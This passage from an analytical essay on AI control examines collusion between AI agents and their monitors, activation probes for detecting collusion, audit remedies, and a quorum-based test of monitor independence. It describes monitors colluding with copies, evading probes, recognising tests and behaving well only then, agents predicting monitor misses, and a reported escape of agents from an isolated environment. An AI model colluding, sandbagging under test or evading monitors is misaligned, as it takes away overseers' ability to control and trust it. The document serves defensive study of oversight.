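Defenders of Drexler reply that such an alliance would be unstable, because any member strong enough to overpower the rest would have a reason to do so. A member that shared some of people's aims might also do better by siding with people. The coin-toss argument also depends on both systems being shut down if one informs on the other, but an operator could promise to keep the informer running.

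If the systems understand their situation and can model each other well, the critics' argument seems stronger to the extent that the systems expect to win. But a system that gets one question, has no memory and can't tell whether the question is a test may not know there is an alliance to join. Drexler's design relies on keeping systems in that position, which is hard with agents that work for days and read whatever they need.

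Copies raise a more immediate problem, because a few companies train the leading models, largely on the same kinds of text, and run many copies of each. Drexler accepts that copies might collude and that an operator may have to count them as one source of information. Some of the proposed precautions still apply to copies. The operator can restrict what they tell each other, deny them a shared clock so they can't coordinate the timing of their actions, and rerun a copy from a saved state to see what it does when the circumstances change.

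Drexler's conditions also make the simplest form of AI monitoring look vulnerable to collusion. When a company uses one of its models as the agent and a copy as the monitor, only two systems have to collude, their histories are nearly identical and they may interact thousands of times. Even some people who find Drexler's argument convincing for large groups doubt that it works for two. The argument is a good reason to add different critics, but it offers little reassurance about an agent and its copy.

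### Detecting collusion from a model's activations

Models may be able to collude without revealing anything in their messages, so an operator could instead examine their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that takes these numbers as input, to tell one kind of behaviour from another.

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, built a benchmark called NARCBench to test this. Its main part has 50 scenarios from 17 fields, in which a committee of four AI agents votes on a decision. In half the runs, some agents have secret instructions to steer the vote. Rose and colleagues trained probes on 16 fields at a time and tested them on the remaining field.

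Rose and colleagues report results as AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random collusion run a higher score than a random honest run. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On these familiar scenarios, the best score was 1.00 for all four models tested. The probes also did well above chance on six unfamiliar kinds of task, such as reviewing code and framing news stories. But when the researchers allowed one false alarm per 100 honest runs, the best method caught only 38% of the collusion on those tasks.

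In practice, that would produce mostly false alarms. If one group of agents in 1,000 colludes, 100 of every 100,000 groups collude. The detector would catch 38 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so staff would investigate about 27 alarms for each real case they found.

The scores were lower still when nobody had told the agents to collude. In that test, pairs of agents sometimes approved each other's work even though a fault kept them from checking it properly. Five detection methods scored between 0.49 and 0.73, and three did no better than guessing. Rose and colleagues note that some of these agents may have judged badly rather than colluded, so the low scores may be partly due to the test itself.

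*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) offers an explanation for the gap. In NARCBench's main tests, every colluder had received a secret instruction and no honest agent had, so a probe could score well just by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction but refused to follow it. A probe built by NARCBench's method couldn't tell the refusers from the colluders, with an AUROC of 0.46. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt a second published type of detector, which flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers.

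They then trained a probe with the refusers among its honest examples. The probe separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and private messages from the model's input, so it had mostly been detecting the instruction. Such a probe could still be useful if an outsider has slipped an instruction to an agent, but it wouldn't help much against two copies that share an aim from training.

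The timing of the test matters too. Once the committee has voted, a rule that only checks for votes for the colluders' option reaches an AUROC of 0.990 without a probe. The same rule detects nothing before the vote, which is when an operator needs a score to stop a bad decision.

Mohsin and Rahman did find some sign of the decision to collude itself. They gave agents identical instructions that left them free to join the collusion or refuse, and trained a probe on their choices. The probe distinguished agents that joined from those that refused with an AUROC of 0.98 on new scenarios. It was much weaker as an alarm, with the best version catching 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

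Another test used a model trained to have the collusive aim, with no mention of it in the instructions. This is the closest test to a monitor that shares an agent's hidden aim. The probe trained with refusers separated the collusive agents from honest ones almost perfectly (0.995), but at its original threshold it flagged 21–28% of the honest runs. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but flagged only 14% of the collusive runs.

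The threshold may be harder to set outside the laboratory, where there may be no honest version of the model for comparison, as Mohsin and Rahman had. If a company's training has given a hidden aim to the model behind both the agent and the monitor, the company may have no way to know what normal activations look like. An operator who rents a model from another company usually can't see its activations at all. Colluders who know about the probe can also evade it somewhat. In one setting, the share caught fell from 87% to 55% when the researchers told the colluders to evade the probe.

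NARCBench's definition of collusion is also narrower than the usual worry about copies. Rose and colleagues require colluders to communicate, although watching each other's past actions counts as communication. Under their definitions, two copies that cooperate only because they reason alike would be coordinating, not colluding, and the main tests don't cover that case.

### Which audit remedies suit AI monitors

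Random assignment carries over fairly well to AI monitors, partly because people choose the monitors. The team that runs an agent has deadlines, and every blocked action delays its work, so it may come to prefer a lenient monitor, much as the plants in Gujarat preferred lenient auditors. Another team should choose the monitor and control its budget. That budget has to give the monitor enough computing time to read a whole change, just as an auditor's fee has to cover the measurements.

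Choosing the monitor at random for each action makes approval harder for the agent to predict. If two of the five models in the pool would collude, a bad action has a 40% chance of approval, well below the 90% that the agent needed in the earlier example. But random choice doesn't help if all five are copies of the agent.

Re-checks probably carry over best to AI monitors. An operator can send a random fifth of the approved actions to a person or an unrelated model, without telling the monitor which ones. Software has an advantage here, because the second checker can examine exactly the same action, while a plant's pollution may change between visits. The second checker shouldn't be another copy of the same model, which would probably share the monitor's mistakes and any hidden aims. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the re-checks never audited the plants in the study.

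If a random 20% of a monitor's approvals are re-checked, a single bad action escapes 80% of the time, but the chance that ten bad actions all escape is only about 11%. Re-checks are therefore much better at exposing repeated collusion than at stopping one disastrous approval. Actions that nobody can undo need the second check before they are carried out.

Planting known bad actions among the real ones can also give a colluding monitor a reason to report. Suppose nine out of ten bad actions that reach the monitor are planted, and it can't tell which. Approving one then has a 10% chance of gaining it 100 and a 90% chance of exposing it. If the penalty for exposure is more than about 11, reporting is the better choice. Without the planted actions, the operator would need to offer a reward of 100 for reporting. This method stops working if the monitor learns to recognise the planted actions.

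Pay is the remedy least likely to work for AI monitors. The researchers in Gujarat knew that auditors wanted money, but an operator doesn't know what a model with hidden aims wants, or how much of it would outweigh the model's interest in the agent's success. The nearest substitute is training, in which developers reinforce a monitor's correct reports. This may work well, but developers can only reinforce reports about actions they already know are bad, and the monitor may learn to report those while still passing others.

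The threat of dismissal has a similar weakness. Auditors in Gujarat could lose future business if the regulator decertified them, but a monitor whose only goal is to advance the agent's aim loses nothing if the operator replaces it after the one action that mattered has gone through.

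## Testing a monitor's independence by what the agent can reach

Monitors may approve the same bad action because they read the same false report, have the same blind spot or share the agent's aims. An operator deciding whether to rely on an approval needs to know whether the agent could have made all the approving monitors fail together, but not which of these causes was responsible. Computer scientists can reason about such joint failures with a method they developed for servers that store copies of the same data.

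### Lists of monitors that can fail together

Suppose a bank stores an account balance on several servers, and a program that requests the balance gets conflicting answers. If attackers control at most two servers, the program can accept any answer that three servers give, because at least one of the three must be outside the attackers' control.

*Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) replaces the limit on how many servers can fail with a list of the sets of servers that might fail together, called a fail-prone system. An attacker who captures one server may also capture others in the same place or under the same administrator, and a break-in that works on one may also work on others with the same hardware and software. A program reading from the servers ignores any answer that comes only from servers inside one listed set, and takes the newest remaining answer.

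Hirt and Maurer (2000), in *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation*, used the same kind of list for people who want to compute a result together without trusting each other. The adversary may corrupt everyone in any one set on the list. According to *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019), the idea arose independently in the two fields.

The same idea gives an exact definition of an agent's reach. Let D(m) be everything that monitor m's verdict depends on, including its evidence, its model, its instructions and its settings. Let c be a collection of these things that the agent can corrupt or exploit at the same time. The monitors that then fail together are

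F(c) = all monitors m for which D(m) includes something in c

The agent's reach is the list of sets of monitors F(c) that it can bring about, excluding any set contained in a larger one. Like a plant's target sets, these sets depend on what an attacker can disable, so the monitors in a set may have little in common.

An approval is sound only if no single listed set contains all the monitors that gave it. The agent can make every monitor in one listed set fail, so if that set contains all the approving monitors, the agent can get a bad action approved. Otherwise, whichever set the agent chose, at least one approving monitor was working properly and would not have approved a bad action.

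An operator also wants good actions to go through. A rule can stop every bad action and pass every good one only if no two listed sets together contain all the monitors. To see why, suppose that sets A and B together contain them all. On Monday the action is good, but every monitor in B wrongly objects. Only the monitors outside B approve, and these are all in A. On Tuesday the action is bad. The agent fools those same monitors into approving, and the monitors in B rightly object. The votes are identical on both days, so any rule based only on the votes must get one of the days wrong.

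If no two listed sets together contain all the monitors, the operator can simply accept every sound approval. Every monitor outside the failing set approves a good action. Those monitors can't all lie inside another listed set, because that set and the failing one would then contain every monitor.

If any *f* of *n* monitors can fail, this means *n* must be greater than 2*f*. Malkhi and Reiter need more than 4*f* servers for their basic design. A writer may have to carry on without hearing from *f* servers, and a reader may miss another *f*. Of the servers that remain, *f* may lie, and there must still be more than *f* honest ones. Hirt and Maurer consider the sets of players an adversary could corrupt. They require that no two of these sets together contain all the players if the adversary only spies, and that no three do if it can also make players misbehave.

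The two-set condition is enough for monitors because they don't have to agree with each other. Each one sends its verdict to a program that counts the approvals. That program must be out of the agent's reach and must show every monitor the same action.

### Four monitors, worked through

Suppose an agent maintains a company's customer database. It first makes each change on a copy, and the database service logs what the change did. Four monitors then decide whether to apply it to the real database:

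| Monitor | What makes the judgement | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | the agent's own model | the agent's report |
| M2 | another model | the agent's report |
| M3 | the agent's own model | the service's log |
| M4 | a fixed rule that rejects more than 500 deletions | the service's log |

The agent can't alter the log. It reports that it corrected 40 addresses, but it has also deleted 3,000 customers.

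If the report is false, M1 and M2 can both fail. If the agent's model has a hidden aim or a blind spot, M1 and M3 can both fail. Assume first that only one of these things can go wrong at a time, so the listed sets are {M1, M2} and {M1, M3}. An approval by M2 and M3 then counts, because neither set contains them both. If the report and the model can go wrong together, the only listed set is {M1, M2, M3}, and the same approval is worthless:

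| Monitors that approve | Report or model can fail, but not both | Both can fail at once |
|---|---|---|
| M1 and M2 | doesn't count | doesn't count |
| M1 and M3 | doesn't count | doesn't count |
| M2 and M3 | counts | doesn't count |
| M1, M2 and M3 | counts | doesn't count |
| M4, alone or with others | counts | counts |

Counting votes gives worse results. In the first case, a rule that needs two approvals out of four passes the deletion when M1 and M2 accept the report. A rule that needs three is safe, but it blocks a good change whenever M1 and M2 wrongly reject it. In the second case, even requiring three approvals fails, because M1, M2 and M3 outvote M4, the only monitor that both read the true log and judged it correctly.

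M4 looks perfect here only because the example assumes its rule covers every bad change. An agent could delete 400 important customers and stay under the limit of 500. If M4 can fail this way on its own, {M4} joins the list. In the first case, the operator can still tell good changes from bad ones by requiring approval from at least two of M2, M3 and M4. M1 adds nothing to this vote, since it fails whenever the report or the model does.

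In the second case, {M1, M2, M3} and {M4} now together contain all the monitors, so no voting rule can work. When the first three approve and M4 objects, the operator can't tell whether the agent has fooled three monitors or M4's fixed rule has rejected a legitimate clean-up. A fifth monitor would help, such as a person who compares the copy with last night's backup. If that person can also make mistakes, but not at the same time as the others, the operator can require approval from two of three groups: the person, M4, and the three language models, which count as one vote no matter how many of them approve.

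Plant designers allow for a random failure on top of the accident, and an operator can do the same by adding one more monitor to each listed set. The two sets in the first case, {M1, M2} and {M1, M3}, become {M1, M2, M3}, {M1, M2, M4} and {M1, M3, M4}. A change then counts as approved only if M2, M3 and M4 all approve it, so a wrong objection from any one of them blocks a good change.

These conclusions depend on the agent being unable to falsify the log. If it could falsify either the report or the log, even if never both at once, the sets {M1, M2} and {M3, M4} would together contain all the monitors. The choice of evidence also matters in practice. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that the monitors that wrongly approved payments together were those that shared an evidence source.

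### The plant criteria, one by one

A list of sets that can fail together also makes it easier to judge which plant criteria apply to monitors:

| Plant criterion | Does it carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Single failure | Carries over changed | An agent can cause one failure and then another, so everything it can make fail together has to count as one failure. |
| Physical separation | Carries over changed | Separate accounts and permissions replace walls and distance, but they don't separate two copies of one model. |
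| One-way communication | Fails | A plant uses it to send data out of the protection system, whereas a monitor has to take in what the agent produced. |
| Diversity | Carries over changed | A difference helps only if it keeps two monitors out of the same listed set. |
| Failing safe | Carries over | Blocking the action when a verdict is missing works whatever the cause, provided that stopping is safe. |
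| Periodic testing | Carries over changed | Tests find broken monitors, but a monitor with hidden aims may behave well only during tests. |

The single-failure criterion needs the largest change, and it has a gap that matters more for AI than for nuclear plants. The *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* distinguish active components, such as pumps, from passive ones, such as pipes. They do not specify when the designer of a cooling system has to assume that a passive component fails. Leniency may be reasonable for pipes, which have no moving parts to jam. But a monitor's passive parts are stored files, such as its instructions and settings, which an agent with permission to edit them can easily change.

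The reactor rules also require less separation than protection against an adversary would. Criterion 17 calls for two physically independent circuits from the grid but allows both to pass through one switchyard. The plant has its own generators in case the switchyard fails. Somebody who wanted to cut the plant off from the grid would target the switchyard, much as an agent would target an administrator account that controls two otherwise separate monitors.

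The database service can still use a one-way link to send its log to a computer that the agent has no other connection to, so that the agent can't edit old entries.

Criterion 26 requires diversity in the form of two independent systems for controlling the nuclear reaction, with different design principles. M3 is a language model and M4 is a fixed rule, so their principles are very different. Using both protects against a blind spot in the model, but a false log would mislead them both. M2 and M3 are both language models, but they are a better pair against a false log or a false report because they read different inputs.

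Of the plant safety criteria, failing safe needs the fewest changes to apply to AI monitors, although an agent could still misuse it. If a security update needs a monitor's approval, an agent could block the update by crashing the monitor. The operator therefore needs another way to approve urgent changes, with its own monitors.

### Where an agent differs from a fault

Plant engineers can often estimate how likely a failure is, and their rules use these estimates. Criterion 4 lets a designer ignore some effects of a burst pipe if approved analyses show that a burst is extremely unlikely. A 2002 NRC report discussed replacing requirements for redundancy, diversity and independence with an overall reliability goal for each system.

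A reliability goal makes no sense for an agent with bad aims, because nobody can measure how often it will choose to attack. The monitors might check a million actions without a joint failure and then fail together on the first day the agent has something to gain. The list therefore contains no probabilities, and a set is either on it or not. Because the list doesn't distinguish a set that the agent could defeat with one false sentence from one that would take months of work, the operator needs another way to decide which to deal with first.

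An agent may also be able to predict its monitor's decisions and submit only a bad action it expects to pass. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of bad actions and the agent has 50 to choose from. If the monitor's misses are independent, the chance that at least one action would pass is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. An agent that predicted the misses perfectly would submit only an action that passes, so the record would show one approval and no rejections. Real predictions will be less accurate, but an agent built on the same model as its monitor starts with an advantage.

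An operator should keep the list of sets away from the agent, because secrecy makes prediction harder. In one version of Malkhi and Reiter's design, the programs that read the data don't need to know which sets the designer expects to fail, so attackers who get hold of such a program learn less about where to strike. But the operator shouldn't leave a set off the list because the list is secret, since an agent that works with the company's files may come across the list.

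Shared weights can link models in a way that no wiring diagram shows. After a fire, engineers can trace the cables to find where they ran together, but two copies of a model can run in different countries, on unconnected networks, and still have the same hidden aim. An operator who rents models may not know that they are related. In the database example, suppose the company that sells M2 built it by further training the agent's own model. A flaw in the original could then affect M1, M2 and M3 at once, and M2 and M3 would no longer be a sound pair, even if the report and the model never failed together.

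The operator can reduce this risk by asking suppliers where each model came from and treating models of unknown origin as related. Assuming they are related may be too pessimistic, since further training can remove a flaw. But adding an entry to the list by mistake only leads to unnecessary precautions, which is a less serious error than leaving one out and making a worthless approval look sound.

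Finally, a language model, unlike a pressure sensor, can sometimes tell a test from an emergency, and it may behave differently in each. Dung and Mai count this kind of change in behaviour, from training to other situations, among their general failure modes, and they judge six of the seven alignment techniques they examined to be vulnerable to it. Operators often rely on techniques like these to make their monitors honest.

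How much this weakens a test depends on how well the monitor recognises tests. Suppose a monitor approves every bad action it believes is real and rejects every one it recognises as a test, and an operator tests it with 100 bad actions. If it recognises 95% of tests, the chance that it rejects all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If it recognises 99.9%, the chance is about 90%, so a perfect score is very weak evidence that it would reject real bad actions.

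A dishonest monitor could approve a bad action only when it is nearly certain that the action is real. It would then pass more tests, but it would also reject some real bad actions that it mistook for tests. Realistic tests are therefore useful even if they never expose a dishonest monitor. But they can't justify taking the monitor off the list, because the agent may be willing to wait for an action that the monitor can recognise as real.

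### When nobody can bound the agent's reach

The test requires a list of what the agent can corrupt, but a more capable agent may corrupt things in ways that nobody thought of. OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment in July 2026, which suggests that even specialists can misjudge what an agent can reach. Dung and Mai classify four of the seven techniques they consider as likely to fail if capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly, and they are unsure about a fifth.

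The objection is right that no list is certain to be complete. If the agent could corrupt anything, the list would have every monitor in one set, and no approval would count. That would be the correct result, because an operator who can't name any evidence or monitor outside the agent's reach has no good reason to rely on the monitors. The operator should then limit the damage the agent can do or not give it the task.

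Most cases are less extreme, and the operator can ask how wrong the list would have to be. One way is to count the fewest separate things that the agent would have to corrupt to get a bad action approved. For the database agent, counting each model, each source of evidence and the fixed rule as one thing, the numbers are:

| Approvals required | Fewest things to corrupt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| M1 and M2 | 1 | the report |
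| M4 alone | 1 | the log |
| M2 and M3 | 2 | the report and the log |
| All four monitors | 2 | the report and the log |
| M2, M3 and the person with the backup | 3 | the report, the log and the backup |

Requiring all four approvals gives no more margin than requiring M2 and M3, because M1 and M4 add no new source of evidence. The person with the backup does add a new source. The operator can also use the margin to see in advance which discoveries would matter. If somebody finds that the agent can write to the log, the margin for M2 and M3 falls to one, and their joint approval is no longer enough.

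The count is reliable only if the things counted are separate. If one administrator has access to the log, the backup and every monitor's settings, an agent that can deceive this person may not need to corrupt anything else. The list of dependencies should therefore include people with access. A sudden jump in the agent's capability could also bring several things within its reach at once, so even a large margin does not guarantee that a monitor will stay independent.

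Some limits depend less on the agent's intelligence than on how the operator has set things up. A log on a computer with no connection to the agent is hard to edit however clever the agent is, although the agent might still persuade somebody to edit it. The operator can also limit the number of attempts. If each attempt to corrupt something succeeds with probability *p*, and each failed attempt leads to detection with probability *d*, the chance that the agent succeeds before anyone catches it is

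p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

With *p* at 0.1% and *d* at 5%, the chance is about 2%. If a more capable agent raises *p* to 2%, the chance rises to 29%, and if the agent also gets better at hiding, so that *d* falls to 1%, it rises to 67%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a limit that held for one model may not hold for its successor. The calculation also assumes that somebody stops the agent at the first detection. If the operator instead treats each failed attempt as a harmless bug, the agent can keep trying.

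### Doubts about nuclear comparisons

Many researchers doubt that nuclear technology is a good guide to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead AI development and that people disagree about AI's risks. Much of this criticism concerns weapons, treaties and proposals for an AI equivalent of the IAEA, so it has little bearing on whether two monitors depend on the same log.

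Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even when the two fields differ a lot, because it can supply concepts and because we learn something by finding out why a successful nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. For example, working out why one-way communication fails for AI monitors shows that a monitor has to take in exactly what a protection system keeps out. But if similarities and differences both count in favour of the analogy, nothing can count against it. A fairer question is whether the plant criteria help operators find shared dependencies they would otherwise have missed, and nobody seems to have tested that. Security engineers might find the same dependencies without knowing anything about reactors, and the mathematics of fail-prone sets doesn't depend on nuclear engineering.

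Ee and colleagues' doubts are more serious for monitors because they concern the safety engineering itself. A reactor can be shut down to a safe state when something goes wrong, but AI systems may have no equivalent. Engineers can estimate how often hardware fails, but software failures come from flaws in the system as a whole and are harder to predict. Reactors come in a few well-understood designs, whereas AI systems vary widely and change quickly. AI developers also face determined adversaries. Ee and colleagues conclude that nuclear safety offers useful principles, including independence and diversity, but that developers shouldn't copy it directly. They recommend cybersecurity as the better model.

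Testing independence by what the agent can reach is largely the right approach for monitors. Listing what an adversary can corrupt is closer to a security analysis than to a reliability calculation, and it doesn't require failure rates. It doesn't solve the problem of finding a safe state, because some tasks still have no good point at which to stop.

The list can also go out of date quickly, whereas a 20-foot gap between two cables stays the same from year to year. When Ee and colleagues wrote in 2023, researchers were disclosing about 20,000 new vulnerabilities a year in common software products. Any of these could suddenly bring a log or a monitor's settings within an agent's reach. An operator would therefore have to revise the list after every serious vulnerability in the software around the monitors, as well as whenever the agent or its permissions change.
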